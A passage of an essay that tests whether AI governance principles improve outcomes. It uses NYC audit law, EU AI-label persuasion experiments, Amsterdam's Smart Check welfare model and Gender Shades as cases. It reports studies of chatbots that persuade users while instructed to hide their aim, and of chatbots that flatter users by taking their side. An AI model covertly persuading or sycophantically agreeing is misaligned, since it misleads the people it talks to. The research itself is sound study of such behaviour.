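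The fifth condition is also unmet, although the law clearly caused employers to buy audits. No document shows that they would otherwise have spent the money on fairer hiring, or that lawmakers chose audits because transparency was on a list of principles. According to Wright and colleagues, the law is based on the theory that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools and that employers would therefore adopt fairer ones. In that theory, the audit is a means to fairer hiring, even though the law's requirements end with the audit.

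### Labels on AI-generated persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system such as a chatbot. Some hope that labels disclosing this will make people harder to manipulate, and researchers have tested this several times.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human expert, and some nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved participants' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although nearly all participants believed the AI label, it made a difference of about 0.1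 points compared with no label, and the results rule out a reduction of more than about two points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations in the week before Article 50 became applicable. Some 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot behaved in the same way for everyone, but participants saw different disclosures:

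| Disclosure | Average change in views |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of those who saw no label also knew that they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure stated that the bot was trying to persuade them, how it would do so, and that it had been instructed to hide this. This disclosure halved the bot's effect but also lowered participants' opinion of the campaign behind it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to avoid such disclosures unless the law requires them.

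Both versions count as transparency, so a company could tick transparency off a checklist with the version that does nothing. But telling people more doesn't always work either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the bot less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more clearly willing to repair the relationship.

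These null results are less firm than the ones on persuasion. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the banner's effect on how right people thought they were includes a reduction of up to 0.19, so a small but worthwhile benefit is still possible.

Some earlier experiments found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds after reading it, and Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of political messages don't necessarily match their effects.

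These experiments show that an identity label is a poor defence against persuasion, but they don't show that it is useless. A label may help people choose what to read, and some people may object to talking to a machine without knowing it, even if it never changes their minds. Persuasion is also only a proxy for harm, since a chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a bad investment has helped them.

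The first condition is met if Article 50 is meant to protect people from influence, because it only requires informing them. The third and fourth are met for persuasion. The second is doubtful, since a banner costs much less than an audit. The fifth is not met, because the experiments concern how people respond to labels, not why legislators chose them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to apply a full set of principles at once in its Smart Check model. The model gave each welfare application a risk score based on city records, such as the applicant's address, family composition, income and earlier claims. It marked high-risk applications for investigation, as the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes.

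Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal in which authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Other governments had taken few precautions with similar systems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

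Amsterdam consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked for the views of people the model would affect. It followed almost every recommendation for ethical AI, according to an account on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. Mark adds in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on a technology speaker's blog, that the city chose an explainable type of model with 15 criteria.

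The first version was biased in testing, and the city revised it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in a pilot on real applications, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. According to Mark, the first version was biased against migrants and men, and the pilot version against Dutch nationals and women. If so, the revision shifted much of the bias to other groups instead of removing it.

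This is partly a success for the city's precautions. The bias tests and the pilot revealed the problem, and Amsterdam stopped before it had used the model on every applicant. Rotterdam and France could not have made that decision on the same grounds because they had not looked for such a problem.

The items on Amsterdam's list contributed very differently to this. Suppose a model wrongly marks 60 of 1,000 honest women for investigation and 40 of 1,000 honest men. An explainable model lets officials tell each of the 60 women which criteria raised her score, but all 60 are still investigated. Consulting applicants may reveal that they dislike the system without reducing the number wrongly marked. Only comparing the 60 with the 40 exposes the bias. This comparison is a control, but it works by measuring something very close to the harm.

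Experts from 35 organisations spent more than a year on a later Dutch guideline. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) explains that they considered how to measure bias while also ensuring effectiveness. Cor Veenman, one of the participants, points out that an unbiased algorithm that delivers no results also fails. A welfare office's model isn't a success either if it finds more fraud by wrongly accusing more women.

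Smart Check meets the second and third conditions, because the city spent years on the model and measured its bias. It partly meets the fourth, because the pilot was still biased but the city then withdrew the model. The first is harder to judge because the guidance mixed a goal, fair treatment, with means such as consultation. Smart Check does not meet the fifth. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was enthusiastic about making the benefits system more efficient and less biased, which are both outcomes. The guidance influenced how Amsterdam built the model, but these accounts don't show that it drew money away from a better way to reduce fraud or false accusations.

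### Gender Shades: an audit that companies acted on

A published audit can improve an outcome. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs. They named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ as companies whose products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' products. All three had released new versions with lower error rates, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women. The paper also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. These did worse than the three companies' updated products.

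This doesn't prove that the publicity caused the improvement, because the technology was advancing quickly and the three companies might have released better versions anyway. Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison because Gender Shades had not measured them, so nobody knows how much they improved over the same period. The error rate is also a property of the software, and lowering it doesn't help someone who objects to the police scanning faces at all. Still, the companies had an obvious reason to respond, and accuracy improved most for the group the audit had drawn attention to.

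Gender Shades and New York's audits both use publicity to reduce bias, but they differ in who controls the audit and how easily the results can be compared. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the test for Gender Shades, applied it to every company and published the results without needing the companies' approval. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the report on its own website. Anyone could compare the companies in Gender Shades and repeat the test a year later, whereas two of New York's audits may use different data and leave out different applicants. A taxonomy entry that reads only "audit" or "transparency" covers both, although Gender Shades produced a measurable improvement and researchers cannot tell whether New York's audits have.

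### Other explanations for the failures

For New York, weak enforcement explains so much that a mixed list is hardly needed. An employer could skip the audit with little risk while complaints went to the wrong office and DCWP rarely looked for violations itself. The penalties were also badly matched to the incentives. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for breaking the law at:

$1,500 a day × 365 days = $547,500 a year

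A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 may therefore find it cheaper to keep the report secret than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. Better enforcement would change this calculation, but it might not reduce discrimination, because an employer could still comply by publishing a bad result.

If a developer can add a label, such as a banner, in an afternoon, it diverts hardly any effort and can be worth having even if it helps only a few people. The more serious worry is that legislators will consider the problem solved and not require the disclosure of intent, which worked better. That would misdirect attention more than money, and it would be even harder to trace.

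The results on explanations and autoencoders are most plausibly due to poor tools. An autoencoder that misses 91% of the true features in a test is not very good yet, and Jabbour blamed the way explanations communicate. If Jabbour is right, clearer explanations should raise clinicians' accuracy when researchers repeat the experiment with the same biased model. If accuracy stays the same after several improvements, it becomes more likely that busy clinicians don't use explanations to check a model, however good the explanations are. Neither result would settle whether patients are owed an explanation for its own sake.

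Amsterdam's problem may simply be difficult. A model can be fair to one group and unfair to another by the same measure, and data from a pilot may differ from the data developers used to correct the model. Even a city whose list put fair treatment at the top and every control beneath the harm it prevents could have built the same model and scrapped it for the same reason.

### The missing documents

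None of the five disappointing cases meets the fifth condition. The last column of this table gives examples of records that could change that.

| Case | Did anyone measure the outcome? | Did it improve? | A record that could meet the fifth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for clinicians | Yes, accuracy on written cases | Not clearly with a biased model | A hospital's reasons for buying explanations instead of a second reader |
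| Sparse autoencoders | Partly, detection of harmful requests | Not compared with a simple probe | A research plan that justifies them by a framework's mention of interpretability |
| Local Law 144 | No | Unknown | Council papers that reject a limit on bias because publishing audits was itself the goal |
| AI labels | Yes, changes in people's views | Only when people also learned the bot's aim | Drafts of Article 50 that drop disclosure of intent because a label already covers "transparency" |
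| Smart Check | Yes, bias in a pilot | Not enough | A budget that favours items in the guidance over a cheaper way to prevent false accusations |
| Gender Shades | Yes, error rates | Yes | None, because the outcome improved |

Such records may exist, but hospitals and companies rarely publish minutes of the meetings where they choose safeguards, and a manager who picked a project because it scored well on a list may not record that reason. The lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that misdirected effort is rare. The cases can't show how common it is either, because people know about them mainly for their striking results.

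Researchers could test the effect of a list with an experiment. They could give 200 risk managers the same budget, the same triage model and the same estimates of how many missed cases each project would prevent. Half would work from a policy that lists explainability, transparency and accountability beside safety, and half from one that puts those three under the harms they are supposed to reduce. If the first group spent more on the explanation screen and prevented fewer missed cases, the list would be the cause, because the groups would differ in nothing else. The experiment should also include a version without estimates, since real managers seldom have them and a mixed list probably has the most influence in their absence.
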